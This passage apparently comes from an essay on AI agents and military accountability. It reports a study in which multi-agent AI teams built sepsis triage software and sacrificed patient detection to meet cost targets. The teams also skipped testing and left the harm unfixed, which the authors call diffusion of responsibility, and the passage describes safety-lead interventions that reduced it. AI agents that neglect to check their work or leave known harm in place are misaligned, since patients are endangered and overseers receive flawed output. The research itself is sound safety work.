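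In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

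The teams often sacrificed more patients to save money than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. The teams were also less likely to test the finished software and discover the harm, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else.

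The researchers then changed how the teams assigned responsibility for safety. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, though it worked unevenly on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by about 32 points.

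Giving one agent a defined job and the power to do it restored much of the checking that a soldier's accountability helps provide, without any threat of punishment. Reporting to the manager failed, and the notice mechanism could fail in the same way, because a drone that only sends its doubts to a busy superior is in much the same position. A human commander whose career is at risk might respond better than the manager agent did, but the study did not test this.

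The evidence has other limits. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the software or tried to fix it. The agents were cooperating on a legitimate task, so the results apply more to carelessness than to crime.

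A third set of tasks involved writing consulting proposals, and some of the requests were ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. The researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With one older model, Claude Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored better on ethics than a single agent. The military counterpart would be a safety lead whose instructions come from outside the unit. Otherwise, a commander who wanted to attack civilians could rewrite the lead's instructions or leave the post empty.
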